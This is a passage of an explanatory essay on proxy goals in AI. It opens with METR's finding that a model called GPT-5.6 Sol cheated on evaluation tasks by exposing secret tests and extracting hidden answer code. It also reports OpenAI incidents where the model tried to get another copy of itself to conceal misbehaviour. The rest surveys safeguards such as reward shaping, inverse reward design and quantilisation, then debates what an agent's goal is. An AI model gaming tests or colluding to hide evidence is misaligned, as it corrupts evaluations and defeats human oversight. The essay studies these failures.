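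| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts removes the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the upper limit exceeds five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest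 is nearly seven working weeks.

In some attempts at one task, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both are cases of exploited tests, in which METR had chosen the proxy. GPT-5.6 Sol was not rewriting itself, but a self-improving system that accepted changes based on the raw score would have favoured changes that made the model better at such exploits. We cannot tell from these results whether the model has high scores as a goal. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

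METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

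## How can a proxy be kept faithful to the goal it stands for?

METR could tell which of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts involved cheating, but an agent acting on a proxy by itself may get no such warning. Designers have therefore looked for safeguards to build in beforehand. They can arrange for the proxy's rewards to cancel out, check options that score well on the proxy against a better measure, treat the proxy as evidence about the goal, or limit how hard the agent pursues the proxy. Most of these safeguards use some of the time or computing power that the proxy was supposed to save.

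### Rewards that cancel out

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting rewards whenever it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

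A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that is higher for states that look more promising. A move from s to s′ then adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task's own reward, where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a higher potential and gives the gain back when it moves down again.

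Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show the effect for a bicycle on a short track. A loop of three places makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose the agent can ride from A to B, from B to C, and from C either back to A or to the goal. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move, and γ is 1. The potential is 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C and 0 at the goal.

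| Move | Task's own reward | With a bonus of 3 for reaching B or C | With potential-based bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C back to A | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| C to the goal | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| One full lap | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Straight from A to the goal | 98 | 104 | 98 |

With the simple bonus, every lap earns 3, so the agent always does better to ride one more lap before it leaves. With potential-based bonuses, the agent loses the 6 units it gained on its way to C when it returns to A. A lap therefore loses 3 and the direct route is worth 98, the same as without a bonus. When γ is below 1, the bonuses on a single lap may not cancel exactly, but over an endless ride that starts in s they total −Φ(s), whichever route the agent takes.

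Ng and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let Q(s, a) be the future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. With the bonuses it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The bonuses lower the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same equation holds for any fixed way of behaving, so nearly optimal behaviour also stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues add that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may lead to worse behaviour unless the designer knows more about the environment.

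The designer of a chess program could use its lead in piece value as a potential. Capturing a queen would then add 9 to the reward, and losing one would subtract 9. The potential has to return to zero when the game ends, which cancels the reward for whatever advantage the program still holds. Otherwise, a draw with two extra queens would earn 18, while a win with equal pieces would earn 1. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the rule also applies when a training run stops after a fixed number of steps.

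### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem is about optimal behaviour, and a bounded agent may never find it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, work out what the bonuses do to an agent that plans only H moves ahead. Along any plan, the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so everything in the middle cancels and leaves

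γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0).

The first term is the potential of the position where planning stops, and the second is the same for every plan. Shaping a chess program's reward with the piece count therefore has the same effect as the traditional design, which counts the pieces at the end of the search. If the program can capture a queen within six moves but the only winning line takes ten, it captures the queen. A program that could search to the end of the game would choose the win with or without the bonuses.

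For an agent that learns, shaping has the same effect as changing its initial estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learner that received the shaping bonuses with one that received none but began with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. He proved that if the two have the same experiences, their estimates change by exactly the same amounts, and that under the usual rules for choosing actions, both have the same probability of taking each action next. A bad potential therefore does no lasting harm to a learner that eventually finds the optimum, but it can greatly delay learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when a learner's estimates start too low, the time it takes to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

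Even a perfect potential can fail in the time available. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25 × 25 grid such a potential, the true value of every square. When all its estimates started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it found the route quickly but took much longer to follow it reliably. Müller and Kudenko correct for this by shifting the whole potential by a constant that compensates for the starting estimates. The shift cannot apply to states where the task ends, so it can wrongly attract the agent to those states or repel it from them.

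They also show that a smooth potential always gives some wrong signals. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent moves from a state with a potential of 50 to one with a potential of 50.5. The bonus is 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005, a small penalty for a step in the right direction. The penalty makes no difference to an agent that has worked out the whole problem, but one early in training may learn to avoid the step.

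Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that, for agents that learn by adjusting a policy directly, the bonuses do not change the average update and can make individual updates noisier. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested this kind of shaping on a humanoid robot and reports that it barely sped up learning, although the results depended less on the size of the bonuses than they did with ordinary shaping. Making the bonuses safe in the limit seems to leave them with rather little influence on learning before then.

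Gupta and colleagues replace the fixed formula with a check on the result. Their learner trains on a blend of the task's own reward and the designer's extra reward. An outer process then scores the trained behaviour by the task's own reward and adjusts the blend. If the extra reward is misleading, the outer process can reduce its weight to zero. It also favours blends that work for a short-sighted learner, because these give quick and useful feedback. In their tests, the method found good behaviour even with badly chosen extra rewards. But it has to evaluate the task's own reward throughout, and its theory assumes that the inner learning converges for each blend.

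Rewards fitted to a particular agent can also fail if the designer has misjudged that agent. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, study a leader who adds rewards to steer a follower. Suppose an owner thinks her courier robot values going to a café at 10.1 and to a depot at 10, so she adds a bonus of 0.2 to the depot. If she has underestimated the café's value by 0.2, the robot will still go to the café. Wu and colleagues compute bonuses that leave a margin for such errors. An agent that later modifies itself may change its values by more than the margin allows, since the owner chose the margin for the agent as it was.

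Potential-based shaping holds up better under self-modification than this. According to Müller and Kudenko, the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during learning, so the agent could rewrite its proxy any number of times, provided it kept the subtraction and the task's own reward. If that reward never arrives, the bonuses still cancel, and every course of action is worth the same to an agent that plans to the end. An agent with a limited planning horizon would instead head for the highest potential within that horizon, so the proxy would in practice be its goal.

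### Checking a shortlist

An agent can use a proxy to draw up a shortlist, then apply a slower, exact measure only to the options on it. In the ten-second example, this earns about 2.3 when the agent spends half its time on each stage and the proxy has a correlation of 0.5. The split matters little there, since spending anywhere from 3 to 9 seconds on exact checks earns about 2.1 to 2.4.

If the second measure is exact, the agent's choice is at least as good as the option the proxy ranks first, because that option is on the shortlist. How much better it is depends on how good the other shortlisted options are. In the earlier house search, 1 listing in 1,000 has a typing error. Suppose every error is large enough to lift its listing above all the accurate ones. The buyer visits the houses at the top of the list and learns their true value. The table gives the average true value of the house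 she picks.

| Listings searched | No visits | 5 visits | 20 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Among 10,000 listings, about ten have errors, so her 20 visits also include the best of the accurate listings. Among 100,000 listings, about a hundred have errors, and all 20 visits are to houses with mistyped listings. The number of checks therefore has to grow with the size of the search. An agent that made its search ten times faster without adding checks would do worse than before.

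The second measure must also have different errors from the first. KataGo's tree search uses more computation to check its network's initial rating of a move, but the search relies on the same network to judge positions, and even a very long search did not stop the adversary from winning most games. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its more promising agents on extra programming tasks from the same benchmark, which reduces the effect of luck but cannot reveal what the benchmark fails to measure. Weco AI's hidden private grade was a more independent check, and the company reports that reward hacking fell in the run that used it.

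The check takes the most work when an agent uses a shortlist to choose its successor, because the exact value of a new program depends on everything the program will do. The agent will have to settle for a trial period or a larger set of tests, which are also proxies. It also matters who can edit the check. Weco's agents could not alter the private grade or see the data behind it. An agent that controls its own check can save time by shortening it, and the shorter check will seem just as good if the agent compares it only with the original proxy.

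### Treating the stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a mobile robot. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt paths and does not anticipate lava. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

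Their robot treats the reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she chose a reward that works well by her own standards in the places where she expected to use it. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote for each kind of terrain, and let w be a candidate for the weights she really has in mind. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each terrain that a robot following w̃ would cross on her test maps. The probability that she would write w̃ is then

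P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃),

where w · φ̃ is the value of that behaviour according to w, and β is higher the better Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, turns this into a probability for each candidate:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) · P(w).

Suppose her test map offers a short route across four squares of grass and a detour on dirt, whose extra time she values at −1. She can write a reward that leads to either route. If she values each square of grass at −1, the detour is worth −1 and the short route −4, so with β = 1 she asks for the detour with a probability of 0.95. If she doesn't mind grass, the detour is worth −1 and the short route 0, and the probability is 0.27. A robot that gave these two cases equal probability, and then read a reward leading to the detour, should be 78% sure that she minds grass. Neither route crosses lava,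 so she would have been just as likely to write the same reward whatever she thought of lava, and the robot's probabilities about lava stay the same.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. If weights of −10, 0 and 10 for lava are equally likely, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward will drive straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of plausible weights and score each step of its route by the worst of them:

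route = argmax Σ min_w w · φ(s_t),

where φ(s_t) describes the terrain at step t. Lava now scores −10, and the robot goes round. Because only differences in reward mean anything, "worst" needs a point of comparison. The researchers got the best results by comparing each step with the average terrain on the robot's training route, which makes the robot prefer journeys like those that Alice tested.

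They tried this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. In one version the robot could recognise lava but had no instructions about it. In another it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the tests lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. In both versions the cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally, and with two sensors it headed for the target, where the sensors agreed. In harder versions the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 numbers for each square, but the cautious robot still did better than the literal one. All the robots did worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a classifier that had never seen lava. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot did worse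 because it had to use a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not such a sum.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer questions. The inference also takes a lot of computation. To judge how likely Alice was to write one reward, the robot has to consider the others she might have written and solve a planning problem for each. The researchers used approximations, and they name planning as the bottleneck in larger worlds. An agent that adopted a proxy because it was short of time would hardly have time for this at every decision, though it might do the inference once and keep the results.

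A further difficulty arises when the designer chose a substitute on purpose. In the hidden-worm experiment, the best internal reward put far more weight on exploring than on eating, because the bird had no memory. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* assumes that Alice expects it to plan almost perfectly. A bird that made the same assumption would conclude that its designer cared mainly about exploring. The paper's definition of the problem also allows a model of a limited agent, with which the bird could work out that the reward for exploring was meant to make up for its lack of memory.

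The approach has one clear advantage when agents can modify themselves. Everitt's realistic agent resists correction because it treats its utility function as final, whereas an agent that is unsure what its designer wants has a reason to accept new evidence. But storing a list of possible rewards takes more memory than storing one, and planning for the worst of them takes more time. If the agent saved resources by keeping only its best guess, it would fix a weight for lava that nobody chose. A successor would need the whole list and a record of where Alice had tested her reward.

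### Limits on optimisation

The remaining safeguard restrains the agent instead of changing the proxy. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced such a design by its researcher Jessica Taylor. Her example is an AI that has to make money on the stock market and has no goal of avoiding a crash. A maximiser picks the most profitable trade it can find. Taylor's quantiliser starts from a base distribution of trades, such as those ordinary people make, ranks the trades by expected profit, and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how common each trade is.

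The quantiliser is then at most 1/q times as likely as an ordinary trader to make any given trade. If ordinary traders' trades cause hidden harm with an expected cost of c, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most c/q, even if every harmful trade is in the top fraction. Suppose profits follow a standard normal distribution, one ordinary trade in a million sets off a crash, and a crash costs 10,000 units.

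| q | Average profit | Highest possible chance of a crash | Profit minus worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | −6.63 |

Each row multiplies the possible harm by ten and adds less profit than the row before. For a pure maximiser, the possible harm has no bound. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong essay, explains Taylor's result that quantilization is the best compromise in one sense. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, no other rule gets a higher average score on the proxy.

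The bound depends on the base distribution, which has to be safe enough to begin with and contain useful options. Ordinary traders may never make a trade that a much more capable agent would rightly choose. The bound also limits harms but not lost benefits. If ordinary traders do some unmeasured good, the most profitable 1% of their trades may do none.

The limit weakens quickly when the agent applies it one step at a time. An agent that chooses from the top half of the options at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence 2^20 (about a million) times as likely. Applying the limit to whole plans avoids this, but whole plans are much harder to sample and score. The limit can weaken in the same way across generations of a self-modifying agent. If each version takes its predecessor's behaviour as the base and chooses from the top half, the twentieth can be about a million times as likely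 as ordinary people to do something harmful. To prevent this, the agent has to keep the original base distribution and measure every successor against it.

A bounded agent can quantilise without much computation. If it draws 1,000 options at random from the base distribution and picks the one with the best proxy score, no option becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as it was under that distribution. Many limited agents come close to doing this unintentionally. The bound no longer holds once the agent learns to construct high-scoring options instead of sampling them. A self-improving agent would look for this sort of improvement, so it could lose the bound without changing its goal.

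Developers of language models more often use a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty limits the average change in behaviour but can allow a huge change in the probability of a rare response. Raising the probability of one response from one in a billion to one in a thousand makes it a million times as likely, but produces a KL divergence of only about 0.013. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would allow it to become at most 100 times as likely. This difference matters most when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, because one rare response can then have an enormous score.

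Early stopping had the same effect on true reward as a KL penalty in Gao's experiments, and it saves computation, but it is hard to know when to stop. With the values used earlier for Gao's best-of-n formula, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the agent should stop when d, the square root of the KL divergence, reaches 2.5. If β is really 0.4, true reward has already fallen back to its starting level by then. Gao and colleagues could estimate α and β because they had the gold reward to measure against. According to "Goldilocks' Law", some gentle amount of optimisation will help, but the designer likewise has to find that amount.

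### When nobody can evaluate the goal

An agent that can occasionally evaluate its ideal goal can use those evaluations to check its proxy. If the proxy is badly wrong about one choice in 1,000, the agent needs to check about 3,000 random choices to have a 95% chance of finding such an error. Checking the choices with the highest proxy scores will often find one sooner, because large overestimates are concentrated there.

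A check is worth keeping, by the standard of the ideal goal, if it prevents more loss than it causes. Suppose running the check loses 1 unit, the proxy has a 5% chance of failing and losing 80 units, and the check would catch half of such failures. The check then saves 2 units on average, so the agent should keep it. If the agent thinks the chance of failure is only 1%, the expected saving is 0.4 units and the agent will remove the check. It then gets no more evidence about how often the proxy fails, so it may never discover that its estimate was wrong. The agent would most likely reach such a low estimate after a long run without failures, but a proxy with a rare, serious fault would produce the same record. The agent could add a check on its own estimate, but that check would also have to prevent more loss than it causes.

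Some ideal goals cannot be audited during the period that matters. For example, if the goal is human welfare over the next century, every measure available this year is a proxy. Quantilisation can still limit the harm, because its bound holds whether or not anyone can measure that harm. Inverse reward design can still mark some situations as unfamiliar. But with either method, the agent gets no signal when it has done badly.

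Such an agent can at least use several proxies and look for disagreement, as the robot with two sensors did. A plan that raises income, health and reported happiness is more likely to serve the goal than one that raises income alone. When the proxies disagree, the agent has a reason to stop and ask someone. Comparing proxies doesn't reveal errors that they all share. It also becomes less useful once the agent selects plans for agreement between the proxies, because its search will then favour plans on which they are all wrong in the same direction.

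## Is there a fact about what an agent's ideal goal is?

Most of these safeguards compare a proxy with something better. The comparison is easy to define for a chess program because the rules of chess determine who has won. It is harder to define for an agent that has never evaluated its ideal goal and perhaps never will. If such an agent only ever acts on proxies, something must make the ideal goal the agent's own, rather than just a description that an observer happens to like.

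### A standard that nobody has to calculate

Moral philosophers have met this problem in act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. Critics objected that nobody could use the theory, because a bystander who stops to compare the consequences of every possible response to a drowning man has in effect chosen to let him drown. Calculating is also an act, so a consistent utilitarian would have to calculate whether to calculate, and would face the same regress as the driver with the map.

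Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replies that these critics confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. In a Polish version of the argument, Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, discusses a Frenchman in wartime England who wonders whether to heat his room beyond the limit the government has asked for. Act utilitarianism gives him a correct answer, which is to do it if and only if no alternative would do more good, but he can't use this answer if he can't tell what the effects would be. Bales claims only that the theory could be true even if weighing likely consequences is an impractical or self-defeating way to find the right act.

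An ideal goal can be a standard of this kind, because an agent's choices can succeed or fail by it even if the agent never uses it to choose. But act utilitarianism, if it is true, applies to the Frenchman whether or not he has heard of it, while an agent's own goal has to depend on something about the agent. Otherwise we could pick any standard, such as the number of spoons in Denmark, and say that the agent was failing to meet it.

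Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, suggests that a standard could be an agent's own even when he isn't thinking about it, if he would act differently were his behavior incompatible with it. He describes a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. The player then concentrates on the game itself, plays better, and comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake. Winning is still his goal, because he would have given up the new approach if his play had not improved. Railton applies the same condition to a "sophisticated hedonist", who wants the happiest life he can have but often acts for the sake of his friends or his work. He would not act this way if it were incompatible with leading that life. Railton adds that people can try to meet this condition but can't guarantee that they will.

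On this account, an agent has an ideal goal if that goal determines which proxies the agent keeps. The doctoral student who counted words in March had an ideal goal, because she was going to read the chapter in April and judge its argument.

Railton also considers the harder possibility that the happiest people are those who would knowingly give up some happiness for other things they value. A sophisticated hedonist might then have reason to stop accepting hedonism. Railton argues that happiness could still be the correct standard for his acts, since he made the change to meet that standard. It is harder to maintain that happiness is still his goal, because he might see no reason to revise his new outlook if it made him miserable. An agent that replaces its ideal goal with a proxy to raise expected utility is in the same position, since it made the change because of the old goal but no longer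 uses that goal to correct its behavior.

### When the program states the objective

The case for an ideal goal that nobody computes is strongest when the agent's program states the objective. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how a goal can be exact and still be too hard for the agent to evaluate. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between them. If the ranking satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, some utility function u represents it. The reward for a step t that follows a history h is then the utility that the step adds:

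r(t; h) = u(h · t) − u(h).

Suppose a robot's program defines success as the number of different doorbells it has rung in a street, so each new bell earns a reward of 1 and each repeat earns 0. To compute this reward, the robot has to remember every bell it has rung. If it can remember only the last one, it might follow the proxy of never ringing the same bell twice in a row. A robot that went back and forth between two houses would satisfy the proxy but never score more than 2. There is a fact about its score even though the robot can't compute it. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded observer may not be able to compute such a reward either.

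They prove that a reward can depend on the latest step alone only if the ranking satisfies a further axiom. In the simplest case, with no discounting, an agent facing two equally likely histories must not care which of them gets an extra step at the start. The doorbell goal breaks this rule. Adding "ring number 1" to the start of a history gains a point if the robot rings only number 2 in that history, but nothing if it rings only number 1.

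However, the line about doorbells expresses the robot's own goal only if it affects what the robot does, for example by making the robot abandon a proxy when a neighbour tells it the true count. If no other part of the program used the line, it would have no more influence on the robot than a label on its case, and would record only what the designer wanted.

### A utility function for every machine

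We could also try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. Tim Tyler, who writes about AI, has argued that utility maximisation can describe any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce, including a thermostat. The method computes what the agent will do from its state and inputs, gives that action the highest utility, and then chooses the action with the highest utility. The result is a utility maximiser that behaves exactly like the original.

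A critic on LessWrong objected to a similar construction by the researcher Daniel Dewey. The critic argued that the maximiser has to simulate the original agent to find out which action deserves the highest utility, so it has already picked the action before labelling it "utility 1", and the label makes no difference to what it does. Tyler replied that the system would not be a utility maximiser without the label, and that dividing an agent into beliefs and utilities shows where the agent is trying to steer the future. Another participant answered that motives help us predict people because people can do so many different things. A thermostat can do very little, so anyone who knows how its switch works gains nothing from knowing its supposed utility function.

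Tyler is right that such a function always exists, but if it counts as the agent's own goal, no proxy can mismatch that goal. Even the simulated bird that kept missing the hidden worm would count as perfectly maximising its own goal, and could fail only by the designer's standard. An agent can fail by its own standard only if its utility function sometimes ranks another available action above the one it takes, which a function copied from its behaviour never does.

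The same difficulty can arise in decision theory. Easwaran writes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that the orthodox view treats preferences between uncertain acts as fundamental. If an agent's preferences are just whatever its choices reveal, an agent that always follows a proxy prefers whatever the proxy ranks highest. He develops an alternative but doesn't claim to have a sufficient argument for rejecting the orthodox view.

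### The robot and the hologram

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that fires a laser at whatever looks blue to its camera. The robot appears to have a goal that its program doesn't contain. In one scenario, a grey projector casts a blue hologram in a room. A machine whose goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world would destroy the projector, but the robot fires through the hologram every time it enters the room. It would do the same if it had a human-level intelligence that understood projectors but couldn't control the laser. If someone fits a lens that swaps blue and yellow, the robot doesn't resist or correct for the change, and starts shooting at yellow things.

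Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". He thinks that adding exceptions for holograms and lenses to its supposed utility function would be like drawing an ever more complicated curve to fit every data point. The designers had a goal, but it was lost when they turned it into code. On this view, the robot has no goal of its own that its rule could fail to match, so shooting at yellow things is a failure only relative to the designers' goal.

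One reader replied that the robot does have a goal, in the sense that a thermostat has one, and that the designers have a different goal. A thermostat acts to keep the temperature at its sensor steady, so if someone puts a candle next to the sensor, the heating stays off and the room gets cold. Alexander answered that he reserves the word "goal" for something that persists when circumstances change. A robot whose goal was to kill terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars. Both sides agree about what the machines will do, and that the owner's goal of a warm room is not the thermostat's.

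Even when the robot has an explicit objective, its goal can be unclear. Another reader, Wei Dai, proposed a robot that does plan. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, its utility function penalises blue cells, and it predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. But the real world is not a grid of coloured cells, so it is unclear what the robot wants from it. One reply argued that tampering with the camera would serve the robot as well as using the laser, since nothing in its utility function requires the grid to match reality. Another argued that the robot wants whatever its present model predicts will leave the fewest blue cells, which may not correspond to any consistent ranking of real outcomes.

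An explicit objective therefore determines what counts as a mismatch only where the agent's concepts fit the world. How many doorbells a robot has rung is a matter of fact, but if a robot's model doesn't include holograms, there may be no fact about whether a hologram counts as a blue thing for that robot.

### What reward leaves behind

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against treating the reward function that designers write for a system as the system's ideal goal. Common training methods use reward to calculate how to adjust a network's parameters. When an action leads to more reward than expected, the adjustment strengthens the computations that produced the action. This process does not require the network to represent the reward, let alone seek it. A network rewarded for reaching a coin may come to seek coins, or to move right,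 without ever having a reason to seize control of the reward counter.

The argument shows that training doesn't automatically make a system seek reward, but some systems might still do so, since a network that understood its training and aimed at high reward would also score well.

If Turner is right, anyone who calls the CoinRun agent's habit of moving right a "proxy for the coin" is judging the agent by its designers' goal. When it ran past the coin to the end of the level, it may have done what it was aiming to do, if it was aiming at anything. By contrast, the agent that Sorg and colleagues built to adjust its own internal reward used the objective reward to correct the internal one while it was running, so a bad internal reward fell short of a standard that the agent itself applied.

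### Expectations without a utility function

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that a rational agent can have preferences without a utility function that it could compute. He starts with a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that an agent's beliefs are about complete physical states of the world, that a utility function assigns each world a number, and that a computer could calculate this number to any desired precision.

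The last requirement rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program that scores a complete history can check the days one at a time and return 10 when it finds a press. If there is no press, it searches forever, because checking any finite number of days can't rule out a later press.

Demski's alternative draws on the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent gives values directly to events, such as "I press the button this week", without first valuing every complete world in which the event occurs. These values are expectations, and they have to fit together. If A and B can't both happen, then

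U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The agent only has to update its expectations as it goes along, not evaluate a complete world. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will never press the button, a 45% chance that it will press it on the first day, 22.5% on the second, and so on, halving each day. The prospect is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After three days without a press, the chance that it will ever press the button has fallen to about 53%, and the prospect is worth about 0.6. After five days it is worth about −5.6. Each of these sums is easy, although no program can compute the utility of every complete history. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent should press it immediately.

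Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can improve its beliefs over time. The agent may update its expectations in any way, as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with a series of bets that it is bound to lose. This version doesn't need a utility function.

On this view, a mismatch is a conflict between the agent's own expectations. A woman values a job offer at 70, then considers that the job is equally likely to be in Leeds, which she values at 40, or York, which she values at 60. The offer should be worth 50 by the formula, so at least one of her numbers is wrong by her own standards, but no hidden function determines which.

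But consistency does not guarantee success. Demski considers an agent that gains something by waiting to press its button. It might put off pressing forever while always expecting to press eventually, and its expectations would never become inconsistent. The agent would therefore have no mismatch to detect, though its designers might object strongly. Demski counts this as a problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people want.

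One reviewer of the essay accepted that preferences should not have to refer to fundamental physics, but did not think Demski had solved the problem, since a full theory would need to specify what language describes the events and how the agent should revise the values it assigns to them. The reviewer also pointed to a rival framework that addresses the problem and keeps utility functions. On computability, the reviewer doubted that anyone needs preferences like those about the button, and gave a case where the expectations can't be computed either. Suppose somebody picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. A computer can simulate any number of days, but it can't compute the probability that the person will ever press the button. Another objection is that such preferences may leave an agent with no best plan. If pressing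 on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing is worth −10, the agent always does better by planning to press a day later, but does worst by never pressing.

Demski later conceded that he had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration" by including computability in the view he attacked. Someone can hold that utility depends on complete worlds and that no agent can compute it. This view is close to the idea of an ideal goal. His argument shows that an agent can manage without such a function, but not that no such function exists.

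There may also be a fact about how an agent's ideal goal ranks some options but not others. *On Goal-Models*, an essay that proposes replacing utility functions with models of how an agent wants the world to be, gives the example of someone who wants to build a great cathedral. She may have a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, and be able to see whether a change brings the building closer to her ideal. But she may have no answer when asked to choose between a 30% chance of one flawed cathedral and a 40% chance of another. A proxy goal that leads to a spoiled nave clearly mismatches her ideal goal, but there may be no fact about whether a proxy ranks the two gambles correctly.

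### What evidence could decide?

Two agents can act on the same proxies even if one has an ideal goal that it would use to correct them and the other has only the proxies. While the proxies work, both agents behave the same way, so an observer can't tell them apart by their ordinary behaviour. An experimenter has to break the connection between the proxy and the suspected goal, let the agent find out, and see whether it corrects the proxy.

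A commenter on Alexander's essay proposed a criterion that explains why this test is informative. An outcome is an agent's goal to the extent that the agent acts as it does because of how its action affects that outcome. If the tennis player learns that his new approach no longer helps him win, he drops it, so its effect on winning explains why he was using it. The blue-shooting robot keeps firing even when its laser has no effect on the hologram, so the laser's effect on the amount of blue doesn't explain why it fires.

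A negative result is hard to interpret when the agent is bounded. The agent may have an ideal goal but lack the time or ability to see that its proxy no longer serves that goal, as when the woman limped round the block to finish her 8,000 steps. The test is fairer if the experimenter tells the agent about the failure in terms it can use and gives it time to respond. A positive result shows only that the agent checks its proxy against something else, which may also be a proxy. The tennis player might drop his approach because his coach had stopped praising him. To find out whether he was after praise or winning, the experimenter would also have to test him in cases where the two diverge, and no finite series of tests can rule out every alternative.

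What an agent says about its goals is weak evidence by itself. Another commenter imagined a version of the robot that answers questions about its values thoughtfully, asks to defer to a wiser version of itself, and then goes back to shooting at blue things. Its answers would be better evidence of its goals if they affected what it shot with the laser.

Researchers have also begun to look for goals inside networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) examined a network from the experiments with mazes and cheese. Eleven of its channels (groups of internal signals) tracked where the cheese was, and changing those signals partly controlled where the agent went. That result is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network used the information to act. But the agent headed for the cheese in some situations and for the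 top right corner in others, and the experiment doesn't show that it had any standard for choosing between them.

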